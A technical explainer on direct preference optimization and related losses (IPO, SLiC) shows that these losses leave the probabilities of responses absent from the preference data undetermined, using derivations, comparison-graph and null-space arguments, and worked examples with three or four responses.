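# Implicit rewards on responses absent from preference data in DPO-style training

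## What does a DPO-style loss measure?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring model and runs as ordinary supervised training. In the paper's tests on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the RLHF baseline. Developers adopted the method quickly, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) names Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects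 that used it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) still starts from DPO, and attributes the better results of its iterative variants largely to an explicit preference model they add.

Each training example consists of a prompt x and a pair of responses, the preferred y_w and the rejected y_l. But a language model assigns some probability to every possible text, and nearly all of those texts appear in no pair. How DPO training changes their probabilities depends first on what its loss measures.

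The policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of its token log-probabilities. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

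### From comparisons to a policy

Comparisons have to become numbers somehow, and DPO does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

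A DPO-style loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two responses being compared. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged. However, the prediction for a pair also stays the same if the rewards of only those two responses shift by the same amount, and that does change the best policy.

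Standard RLHF fits r to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a positive number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π.

This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and divide by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define

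Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

a sum over all possible responses, and

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize becomes KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is π_r. To get π_r, we multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e², about 7.4.

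Nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible text, which makes the formula hard to use directly. DPO turns it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards, and in that difference the awkward term appears twice with opposite signs:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = {β log[π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x)} − {β log[π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + β log Z(x)}.

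Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two copies of β log Z(x) are equal and cancel. What remains is to put this difference into σ, write the policy in training, π_θ, where the optimal policy stood, and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

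Training minimizes the average of L over the dataset. The log-ratio of a response, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is the change in its log-probability from the reference policy to the current policy. The response's implicit reward is β times this log-ratio. DPO fits this implicit reward instead of an explicit reward model.

The cancellation of Z(x) makes DPO practical, but it also removes the only term in the derivation that involved all the other responses to the prompt. The resulting loss has no term for any response outside the pair. It also lacks the KL average over the policy's own responses, and β remains only as a multiplier on a difference of log-ratios.

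### The family of DPO-style losses

Let ρ be the log-ratio of y_w minus the log-ratio of y_l. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that the losses of several methods have the form g(βρ) and differ only in g. They treat learning from preferences as binary classification, where the label is the rater's choice and βρ is the prediction, so the textbook classification losses can serve as g.

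| Method | Loss g(z), with z = βρ | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | At no finite z; it approaches 0 as z grows |
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1)² | At z = 1 exactly |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | At every z of 1 or more |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduced IPO (identity preference optimization). The table shows one reason for the squared form. When the preferred response wins every comparison, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas the squared loss rises once the gap passes its target. IPO is usually written as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², as in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Setting β = 2τ gives the version in the table, up to a constant factor.

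The name SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) can refer to two different losses. The one in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) has no reference policy. It applies a hinge with a margin δ to the plain difference of log-probabilities, and adds a supervised term that rewards a high probability for a target text. The hinge on log-ratios appears in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) as "hinge-norm", and later comparisons of DPO-style losses mostly use the name SLiC for this version. The difference matters for absent responses because the supervised term, unlike the hinge, depends on the actual level of a probability.

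All of these losses measure change from the reference policy, so a low loss does not guarantee that the policy ranks even the two responses in the pair correctly. For example, in IPO with β = 0.5, the target is ρ = 2, a shift in the odds by a factor of about 7.4. If the reference policy made the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero loss on that pair still makes the rejected response about 13.5 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* states that zero IPO loss implies the wrong ranking whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than the target margin ρ.

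### A whole response as one action

DPO's original derivation assigns one reward to each complete response. In reinforcement learning, this setup is called a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, and the episode ends. Here the prompt is the context and the complete response is the action. This choice follows from the data, since a rater reads two finished texts and gives one verdict on the pair rather than judging each word. The algebra also relies on it, because Z(x) cancels only when both responses start from the same state. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) points out that DPO is limited to such comparisons. *From r to Q* (2024) later gave a token-level derivation.

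This bandit has an enormous number of actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of just twenty tokens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes preference datasets as covering a "minuscule portion" of the space of prompts and responses. Two responses that differ by one comma are different actions, and the loss does not require their rewards to be close. If their rewards do move together, it is because both depend on the same neural network parameters.

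### One pair by hand

Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.2 to y_w, 0.2 to y_l and 0.6 to all other responses combined, and β = 0.5. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so ρ = 0 and the DPO loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.693.

Now suppose training moves y_w to 0.4 and y_l to 0.1 (policy A in the table below). The log-ratios are log(0.4/0.2) = log 2 and log(0.1/0.2) = −log 2. Their difference is ρ = log 4 ≈ 1.386, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 0.693. The logistic function gives σ(0.693) = 2/3, so the policy now implies a two-in-three chance that a rater picks y_w, and the loss is −log(2/3) ≈ 0.405. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a shortcut for cases where the reference policy assigns both responses the same probability. The one-pair loss is then log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the new probabilities of y_w and y_l.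 Here that is log(1 + 0.25^0.5) = log 1.5, again about 0.405.

Lowering both log-probabilities by log 10 divides both probabilities by ten and gives policy B. The log-ratios are now log(1/5) and log(1/20), both negative, but their difference is still log 4.

| | y_w | y_l | All other responses | DPO loss | IPO loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
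| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.094 | 0.307 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.094 | 0.307 |

The common shift cancels, as Z(x) did, because it appears once with each sign. Policy A doubled the probability of the response that the rater liked. Policy B cut it to a fifth and moved 95% of all probability to texts that no rater compared. The loss is the same in both cases, whether those other texts are excellent answers or gibberish. IPO's fixed target does not prevent this, because it fixes the difference between the two log-ratios but not their level. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) makes the same point about IPO more generally, showing that minimizing its loss fixes the ratio between the two compared responses but not the probability of a third.

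These numbers are realistic for prompts with very short answers. A response of a hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability to begin with, so cutting that probability to a tenth frees almost none for other responses. The shift becomes important when the same parameter change also lowers the probability of many similar responses.

### Absent and poorly covered responses

A response is absent if it appears in no preference pair for the prompt. The loss doesn't change as long as the gaps in implicit reward within the pairs stay the same, so an absent response's implicit reward can take any value that still lets the probabilities sum to one. Policies A and B are two of the policies that have equal loss as a result.

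A poorly covered response appears in the preference data, but in so few pairs that chance dominates its labels, so the constraint the loss places on it is noisy. Suppose raters would prefer response y to response y′ 60% of the time. A hundred comparisons will usually split close to 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry fit is then a reward gap of around 0.4 in favour of y. A single comparison will favour y′ 40% of the time. Whichever response it favours, one label amounts to an observed win rate of 100%, for which the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the logistic loss pushes the policy toward an extreme preference based on one rater's choice. This is close to ordinary practice. Fisch and colleagues expect one annotation per pair, or at most a few, while the policies have billions of parameters.

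More labels on the same pairs fix poor coverage, but an absent response stays unconstrained until someone includes it in a comparison. Absence can be analyzed with exact algebra because a response is either absent or not, while poor coverage is a matter of degree and requires statistics.

The distinction matters for overoptimization, in which further training against a learned measure of quality makes the real quality worse. Researchers usually blame this on a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses too high. In a 2024 study of DPO, IPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline, although none of these methods trains a separate reward model. They argue that it happens because the loss does not fully constrain the implicit reward on responses outside the data.

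## Which policies have the same loss?

The implicit reward of a response absent from the preference data can change without affecting a DPO-style loss, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. For a single prompt, we can work out exactly how much these rewards can vary and whether policies with the same loss can differ in any other way.

Suppose the prompt has K possible responses, all with positive reference probability, and the policy has one free parameter for each. Such a tabular policy can set each probability separately, as long as they sum to one. A neural network can't, because its responses share parameters, but the tabular case shows what the loss alone determines.

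### Counting the free dimensions

The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses compared in the data. Two responses belong to the same component if a chain of comparisons links them. A response that appears in no comparison is a component by itself. Let m be the number of components.

Let s(y) be the log-ratio of response y. The loss is a sum of terms g(β(s(y_w) − s(y_l))), one per comparison, and the two responses in a comparison always lie in the same component. Multiplying every probability in one component by the same factor adds the same constant to every log-ratio in that component, so the differences within pairs stay the same, and so does the loss. Each component can have its own factor, as long as the new probabilities sum to one.

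For DPO and IPO, there are no other ways to keep the loss at its minimum, if a finite minimum exists. Both losses are strictly convex in the gap between two log-ratios, so the loss at the average of two different gaps is lower than the average of their losses. If two policies both reached the minimum but had different gaps for some compared pair, we could average their log-ratios for each response. The resulting probabilities may not sum to one, but adding the same constant to every log-ratio fixes this without changing the gaps. The averaged policy would then have a loss below the minimum, which is impossible. So all minimizing policies have the same gap for every compared pair. Adding up gaps along a chain of compared pairs shows that they also give the same relative probability to any two responses in the same component.

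Every minimizing policy therefore has the form

π(y) = p_C · q_C(y), for y in component C.

Here q_C is a probability distribution over the responses in C, and p_C is the total probability of the component. The data determine q_C but not p_C. Any positive totals p₁, …, p_m that sum to one give the same loss, which leaves m − 1 free dimensions. Counting the fixed ratios gives the same result. A policy over K responses has K − 1 dimensions, and a component with k responses has k − 1 independent fixed ratios. The m components therefore have K − m fixed ratios in total, which leaves (K − 1) − (K − m) = m − 1 free dimensions.

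Each comparison can merge at most two components, so n comparisons leave at least K − n components. If the prompt has only one pair, the loss fixes one dimension out of K − 1, which is about 10⁹⁴ for twenty-token responses. This kind of data contains no comparisons between different prompts, so the total number of free dimensions is the sum over prompts.

Even unlimited labels on the same pairs would not determine m. *The Importance of Online Data* proves its result about IPO for the population loss, which uses the exact preference probabilities instead of a finite sample of labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar lemma for DPO's population loss. If a policy minimizes that loss, so does any policy made by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses that the data can contain by one common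 factor and distributing the remaining probability over other responses in any way.

The lemma gives the complete set of minimizers only when comparisons connect all the seen responses. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare responses across the two pairs, each pair's probabilities can be scaled by a separate factor. Probability can then move between the pairs as well as from seen responses to unseen ones.

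### Four responses

In this example, a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and β = 1. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Raters compare A with B four times and prefer A three times. They never compare C or D with another response.

Let d be the log-ratio of A minus the log-ratio of B. The average DPO loss over the four labels is

−¾ log σ(d) − ¼ log σ(−d).

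Its derivative is σ(d) − ¾, so the minimum is at σ(d) = ¾, or d = log 3. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) derives the general rule for a method closely related to DPO. If one option wins c₁ times and the other c₂ times, the best-fitting gap is log(c₁/c₂). Here d measures the change from the reference policy, which already favoured A by 4 to 3, so the probability ratio of A to B is 3 × 0.4/0.3 = 4.

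The components are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, so m = 3 and two dimensions are free. The minimizing policies are all those of the form (0.8p, 0.2p, c, d′), where p, c and d′ are positive and sum to one. Here are two of them:

| Response | Reference probability | Policy 1: probability | Policy 1: implicit reward | Policy 2: probability | Policy 2: implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.336 | 0.08 | −1.609 |
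| B | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.762 | 0.02 | −2.708 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.693 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.079 |

Both policies have an average loss of about 0.562. Under each, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1.099 (log 3), and this is the only gap that has to be the same for both. Policy 1 moves probability from B to A and leaves C and D unchanged. Policy 2 cuts A to a fifth of its reference probability and produces D 80% of the time.

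The two policies also imply different results for comparisons that nobody has made. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, policy 1's implicit rewards give A about a 58% chance of beating D, while policy 2's give it about 2%. A single round of comparisons between A and D could show which prediction is closer. It would also connect D to the component containing A and B, leaving the probability of C as the only free dimension.

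### The query matrix and its null space

Rafailov and colleagues show that the minimum is not unique by means of linear algebra. They turn each comparison into a "query" vector with one entry for every prompt and response. The entry is +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

Σᵢ g(β qᵢ · (log π − log π_ref)),

where the dot product picks out the difference of two log-ratios. Stacking the query vectors as rows gives a matrix Q. The null space of Q is the set of vectors u for which Qu = 0. Adding such a vector to log π changes none of the dot products, so it leaves the loss the same.

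In the four-response example, Q has three rows equal to (1, −1, 0, 0) and one equal to (−1, 1, 0, 0). Its null space is spanned by three vectors, one for each component: (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The null space of Q has one dimension per component for any data, because Qu = 0 requires u to have the same value at both ends of every comparison and therefore throughout each component. With m components, the null space has m dimensions, and requiring probabilities to sum to one removes one of them.

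Q always has a nontrivial null space, however many comparisons there are, because every row sums to zero and Q therefore sends the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to zero. Rafailov and colleagues say only that a nontrivial null space is likely, because Q has many more columns than rows. Hejna and colleagues observe that a policy can't shift along this vector, since raising every log-probability by the same amount would push the total probability above one. The sum-to-one rule doesn't prevent a shift of one component, however, because another component can shift to compensate.

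The appendix to Hejna and colleagues uses this to construct equal-loss policies. Their method learns from comparisons between segments of behaviour, such as a robot's movements over several steps. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state. Rafailov and colleagues adapted the construction as their Proposition 1. It has two conditions:

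1. Some nonzero vector in the null space of Q has all its nonzero entries on responses that appear in the data.
2. Every prompt has at least one response that does not appear in the data.

If both hold, the proposition concludes, infinitely many minima of the loss place weight on responses outside the data.

The proof first changes the probabilities of the seen responses, then makes the total equal one again. Adding u = (−log 7, −log 7, 0, 0) to the log-probabilities of policy 1 divides the probabilities of A and B by seven. This gives (0.08, 0.02, 0.2, 0.1), which sums to 0.4. Adding v = (0, 0, 0, log 7) then raises D from 0.1 to 0.7 and brings the total back to one. Both vectors lie in the null space, so (0.08, 0.02, 0.2, 0.7) has the same loss as policy 1. Moving 0.1 from C to D then gives policy 2.

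Every preference dataset satisfies the first condition, even if no labels conflict. Rafailov and colleagues describe this condition as the harder one to satisfy, and offer conflicting preferences as a way to satisfy it. But we can take any comparison and lower the log-probabilities of both responses by one. The query vector multiplies one of these changes by +1 and the other by −1, so they cancel. If either response also appears in other comparisons, we lower the log-probability of every response connected to it through comparisons by the same amount. These changes form a nonzero vector in the null space, with all its nonzero entries on seen responses.

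The proposition is about minima, and DPO's logistic loss has no finite minimum when every rater prefers A to B. Conflicting labels give it one, so the proposition applies, but they do not create the freedom to change the policy without changing the loss. IPO has a finite minimum even for one pair with one label, so there the proposition needs only an absent response.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, a paper whose method later took the name C2-DPO, put the same argument in terms of one equation with two unknowns. They soften the labels, so that the target chance of the preferred response winning is 1 − ε instead of 1. A policy that meets the target satisfies

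π(y_w) = η π(y_l), where η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l).

In the paper's example, ε = 1/11, β = 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, which gives η = 20. The pair (0.4, 0.02) satisfies the equation, and both probabilities are higher than their reference values. The paper gives (0.001, 0.0002) as an example of both probabilities falling, but the ratio of that pair is 5. The pair (0.001, 0.00005) has the right ratio, and both of its probabilities are below their reference values. The two probabilities can rise together only until they sum to one, but the equation sets no lower limit on how far they can fall together.

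Several research groups have observed that preferred responses become less likely during training, and Asadi and colleagues call this underspecification the root cause. It explains how these probabilities can fall while the loss is low, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same equation also allows them to rise. Whether they rise or fall depends on the optimizer and the network.

The network may also be unable to represent some of these policies, because responses share parameters and changing one response's probability usually changes others. But each compared pair puts at most one condition on the parameters, and a language model typically has far more parameters than its dataset has comparisons. Sharing parameters therefore does not in general make the solution unique.

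### One label for each pair

The count of m − 1 dimensions assumed a finite minimum. With a single label for each pair, DPO often has no finite minimum. Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the dataset has n pairs with one label each, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy is tabular.

Each pair's loss approaches zero only as its gap in log-ratio grows without bound, and because the pairs have no responses in common, all n gaps can grow at once. In Proposition 1, Fisch and colleagues show that for any β above zero, the ratio of π(y_w)/π(y_l) to its value under the reference policy goes to infinity in every pair. A larger β changes how quickly the loss falls as the gaps grow, but not this limit.

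Their Corollary 1 describes the policies at the end of this process. A policy is a global minimizer, in this limiting sense, if and only if

- the total probability of all responses that never appear as the rejected one approaches 1, and
- every preferred response keeps a positive probability.

The second requirement has to hold in the limit, not just at each step. If a preferred response's probability shrinks like ε² while its rejected partner's shrinks like ε, both are positive at every step, but the ratio of preferred to rejected falls toward zero and the loss grows.

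The phrase "responses that never appear as the rejected one" covers both the n preferred responses and every absent response. Under the corollary, the preferred responses' share of the probability can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is positive. For example, if the four responses from earlier have just one label, in favour of A over B, the policy (0.4, 0.0003, 0.3, 0.2997) raises the odds of A against B to 1,000 times their reference value and has a loss of about 0.001. The policy (0.004, 0.000003, 0.003, 0.992997) has the same odds and the same loss, but it produces A a hundred times less often and gives D more than 99% of the probability. Removing B's remaining probability would move either policy's loss toward zero.

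The number of free dimensions is the same as before. With n separate pairs, there are m = K − n components. In the limit, each pair's total probability goes to its preferred response, so all the probability is on the n preferred responses and the K − 2n absent ones. It can be divided among these K − n responses in any way, which gives K − n − 1 = m − 1 free dimensions.

Fisch and colleagues compare this to overfitting. Unlike an overfitted model, which normally reproduces its training examples too faithfully, the policy can fit every label almost perfectly while almost never producing the responses that raters preferred.

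### IPO's fixed gap and the hinge loss's flat region

The other losses behave differently inside a component. For the comparison of A with B at β = 1, these are the gaps d in log-ratio that minimize each loss after four labels:

| Labels | DPO | IPO | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins all four | None; the loss falls as d grows | 1 | Any d of 1 or more |
| A wins three, B wins one | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.5 | 1 |
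| Two wins each | 0 | 0 | Any d from −1 to 1 |

IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 2p − 1, where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. If A wins three out of four, IPO sets the probability ratio of A to B at e^0.5 × 4/3, or about 2.2 to 1, while DPO sets it at 4 to 1.

IPO also has a finite minimum when its targets are incompatible. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. The squared loss has a target gap of 1 for each pair, but the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the other two. The loss is smallest when the gaps are ⅔ from A to B, ⅔ from B to C and 4/3 from A to C. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a solution always exists, and every solution has the same gaps.

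None of this affects how probability is divided among components. For every result in the table, IPO constrains C and D no more than DPO does. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) remarks that the data "almost always" contain too few constraints for IPO to have a unique best policy, and that IPO's KL regularization then fails as well.

The hinge loss constrains the policy even less. Once the gap in a unanimous pair reaches 1, increasing it further doesn't change the loss, so the ratio within the pair is also undetermined. If A wins all four comparisons, every policy that makes A at least 3.62 times as likely as B has zero loss. These policies form a region with three dimensions, as many as the whole space of policies over four responses. With an even split, the loss is also constant from d = −1 to d = 1. So for the hinge loss, m − 1 is only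 a lower bound on the number of free dimensions.

### When is the policy unique?

If the comparison graph is connected, m = 1, so there are no separate components for probability to move between. For IPO with a tabular policy, this is enough to make the minimizer unique. Connecting K responses takes at least K − 1 comparisons, and exactly K − 1 are enough only if they form a tree that reaches every response.

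For a single prompt, DPO with a tabular policy is the classical problem of estimating Bradley-Terry strengths from comparisons, where response y has strength (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β. The comparisons form a directed graph, with an arrow from y to y′ if at least one rater preferred y to y′. The graph is strongly connected if every response can be reached from every other by following arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) uses this graph to restate Ford's 1957 theorem that, once some constraint fixes the overall scale, a unique finite estimate exists if and only if the graph is strongly connected. For a policy, that constraint is that the probabilities sum to one.

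*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits the strong connectivity condition to Zermelo (1929) as well as Ford, and notes that ordinary connectedness is not enough. If A beats B and B beats C, the graph is connected, but no chain of wins leads from C back to A, and the reward gaps grow without limit. If C also beats A, the wins form a cycle and the loss reaches its minimum at finite gaps. The conflict DPO requires can therefore run through several pairs, even when no single pair has conflicting labels. Nobody can verify strong connectivity before the comparisons are made, because it depends on their results.

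Failing the condition is sometimes harmless. Suppose raters prefer A to B in three of four comparisons and prefer both to C every time. DPO then pushes C's probability toward zero and keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's finite. If these are the only three responses, the limiting policy is unique, and the developer may want a response that always loses to have no probability. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, by Butler and Whelan, uses graph theory to analyze such data, where some estimated win probabilities reach 0 or 1.

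Even when the graph is connected, DPO can fail to determine a unique policy. Suppose A beats C once and B beats C once, and nobody compares A with B. All three responses are in one component, so the policy is unique with IPO. With DPO, the loss approaches zero as C's probability vanishes, and the rest can be split between A and B in any proportion. In general, split the responses into groups so that arrows lead both ways, directly or through others, between any two members of a group. In the limit, DPO removes all probability from any group with a member that has lost to an outsider. The total probability can be split among the undefeated groups in any proportion. Absent responses have never lost, so they count as undefeated, and Corollary 1 in Fisch and colleagues is a special case.

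For IPO, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give the unique policy as a formula. They assume a list of K candidate responses and draw both members of each pair independently from a sampling distribution μ that gives every candidate a positive probability. Every pair then turns up eventually, which makes the graph connected. With exact preference probabilities, the solution is

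π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp(b · wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the probability that response i beats an opponent drawn from μ, and b is a positive number that becomes smaller as the KL penalty becomes stronger.

The formula shows that a unique policy can still be a bad one. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If μ gives A and B probability 0.1 each and C 0.8, then A's average win rate is 0.59 and B's is 0.88 (counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win). If the three responses have equal reference probabilities, IPO makes B more likely than A, even though raters prefer A to both of the others. Chen and colleagues prove that every fixed sampling distribution leads to this kind of error for some preferences. But if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks the candidates correctly for every such μ.

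All these conditions can realistically be met for a short list of candidate responses, but not for open-ended text, because n comparisons can connect at most n + 1 of the possible responses to a prompt.

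## What do the three-response examples show?

The smallest case in which a DPO-style loss does not fully determine the response probabilities has three responses to one prompt, two that raters compared and one that is absent from the preference data. Several papers use a case like this as a counterexample. Their assumptions about the reference policy and the labels differ, and some are false for language models.

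### One label and a reference probability of zero

In the example from Xu and colleagues, the data contain a single comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

y₁ and y₂ have equal reference probabilities, so if the trained policy gives them probabilities a and b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). If b is zero, the loss is zero for every positive a. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore fits the label as well as (1, 0, 0) does, although it gives 90% of the probability to a response that no rater saw. RLHF can't produce this policy, because it only multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and y₃ starts at zero. Xu and colleagues use this difference to complete a proof that RLHF's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's.

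The example contains two kinds of zero, which cause different problems. The trained policy's probability for y₂ only approaches zero, as with any unanimous label, and it does so slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, Xu and colleagues' default for language models, making y₁ 1,000 times as likely as y₂ still leaves a loss of about 0.41. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes odds of about 10²⁰ to 1. The argument still holds, because policies with the same finite odds between y₁ and y₂ have the same loss.

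The reference policy's zero on y₃ is a more serious problem. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are positive, so every token, and therefore every finite text, has a nonzero probability. With a true zero, the log-ratio of y₃ is log(0.9/0), so both it and the implicit reward are infinite. A sceptic could fairly object that the example is about a text the original model could never have written.

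### The same example with a positive reference probability

The objection disappears if we give y₃ a small reference probability, such as π_ref = (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). The two compared responses still have equal reference probabilities, so the loss formula is unchanged and (0.1, 0, 0.9) still has zero loss. We can now compute the implicit reward of y₃, which is β log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5β. The implicit reward of y₁ is β log(0.1/0.495), or about −1.6β. The unrated response therefore has the highest implicit reward of the three, and the preferred response has a negative one.

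The RLHF penalty uses the divergence KL(π‖π_ref), also called the reverse KL. For the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), it is 0.1 × (−1.6) + 0.9 × 4.5, or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The response y₂ adds nothing because the policy never produces it. For (1, 0, 0), the reverse KL is log(1/0.495), or about 0.7 nats. This means that the responses the first policy produces are, on geometric average, about 49 times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy, while for the second policy the factor is about 2. The DPO loss is zero for both. If the reference probability of y₃ were one in a million, the reverse KL of (0.1, 0, 0.9) would rise to about 12.2 nats, and the loss would still be zero.

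IPO also removes the remaining zero, because the gap that minimizes its loss is finite. At β = 1, that gap makes y₁ about 2.72 times as likely as y₂. For each method, the table gives two policies with the lowest possible loss, all at β = 1 and with the repaired reference policy.

| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Loss | Implicit reward of y₁ | Implicit reward of y₃ | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
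| DPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.60 | 4.50 | 3.89 |
| IPO | 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.11 |
| IPO | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0 | −1.91 | 4.50 | 3.83 |

The two IPO policies show this without any limits or infinities. In the last row of the table, the ratio of y₁ to y₂ is exactly on target, but y₃ is 90 times as likely as it was. The two policies also illustrate an objection in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* to the claim that IPO's loss always pulls the policy toward the reference policy.

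With the repair, y₃ has a positive reference probability, so RLHF can produce the bad policy too. For that to happen, a reward model would have to rate y₃ about 6.1β above y₁ and rate y₂ extremely low. At β = 0.1, the gap between y₃ and y₁ is only 0.61, which corresponds to a 65% chance that a rater picks y₃ over y₁. The repaired example therefore shows that the DPO loss doesn't account for distance from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that RLHF would have avoided the same mistake.

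Xu and colleagues call the narrow coverage of the preference data the root cause of the bad policy in this example, while *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the form of the loss is partly responsible. With three responses, either adding a comparison in which y₃ loses to y₁ or adding a penalty on the reverse KL would rule out that policy. For open-ended text, only the penalty can be applied in full, because comparisons cannot cover every possible response.

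### Two opposite labels

Rafailov and colleagues use three responses and two labels, one for y₁ over y₂ and one for y₂ over y₁. They state that the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimize the DPO loss, as does any policy with equal weight on y₁ and y₂.

If y₁ and y₂ each win once, the DPO loss reaches its minimum of log 2 when the gap d between their log-ratios is zero. The ratio of their probabilities then stays at its reference value, so "equal weight" is correct only if the reference policy already gave the two responses equal weight. Rafailov and colleagues don't state this assumption. If the reference policy were (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the minimizing policies would be those that keep y₁ three times as likely as y₂, which excludes (0.5, 0.5, 0).

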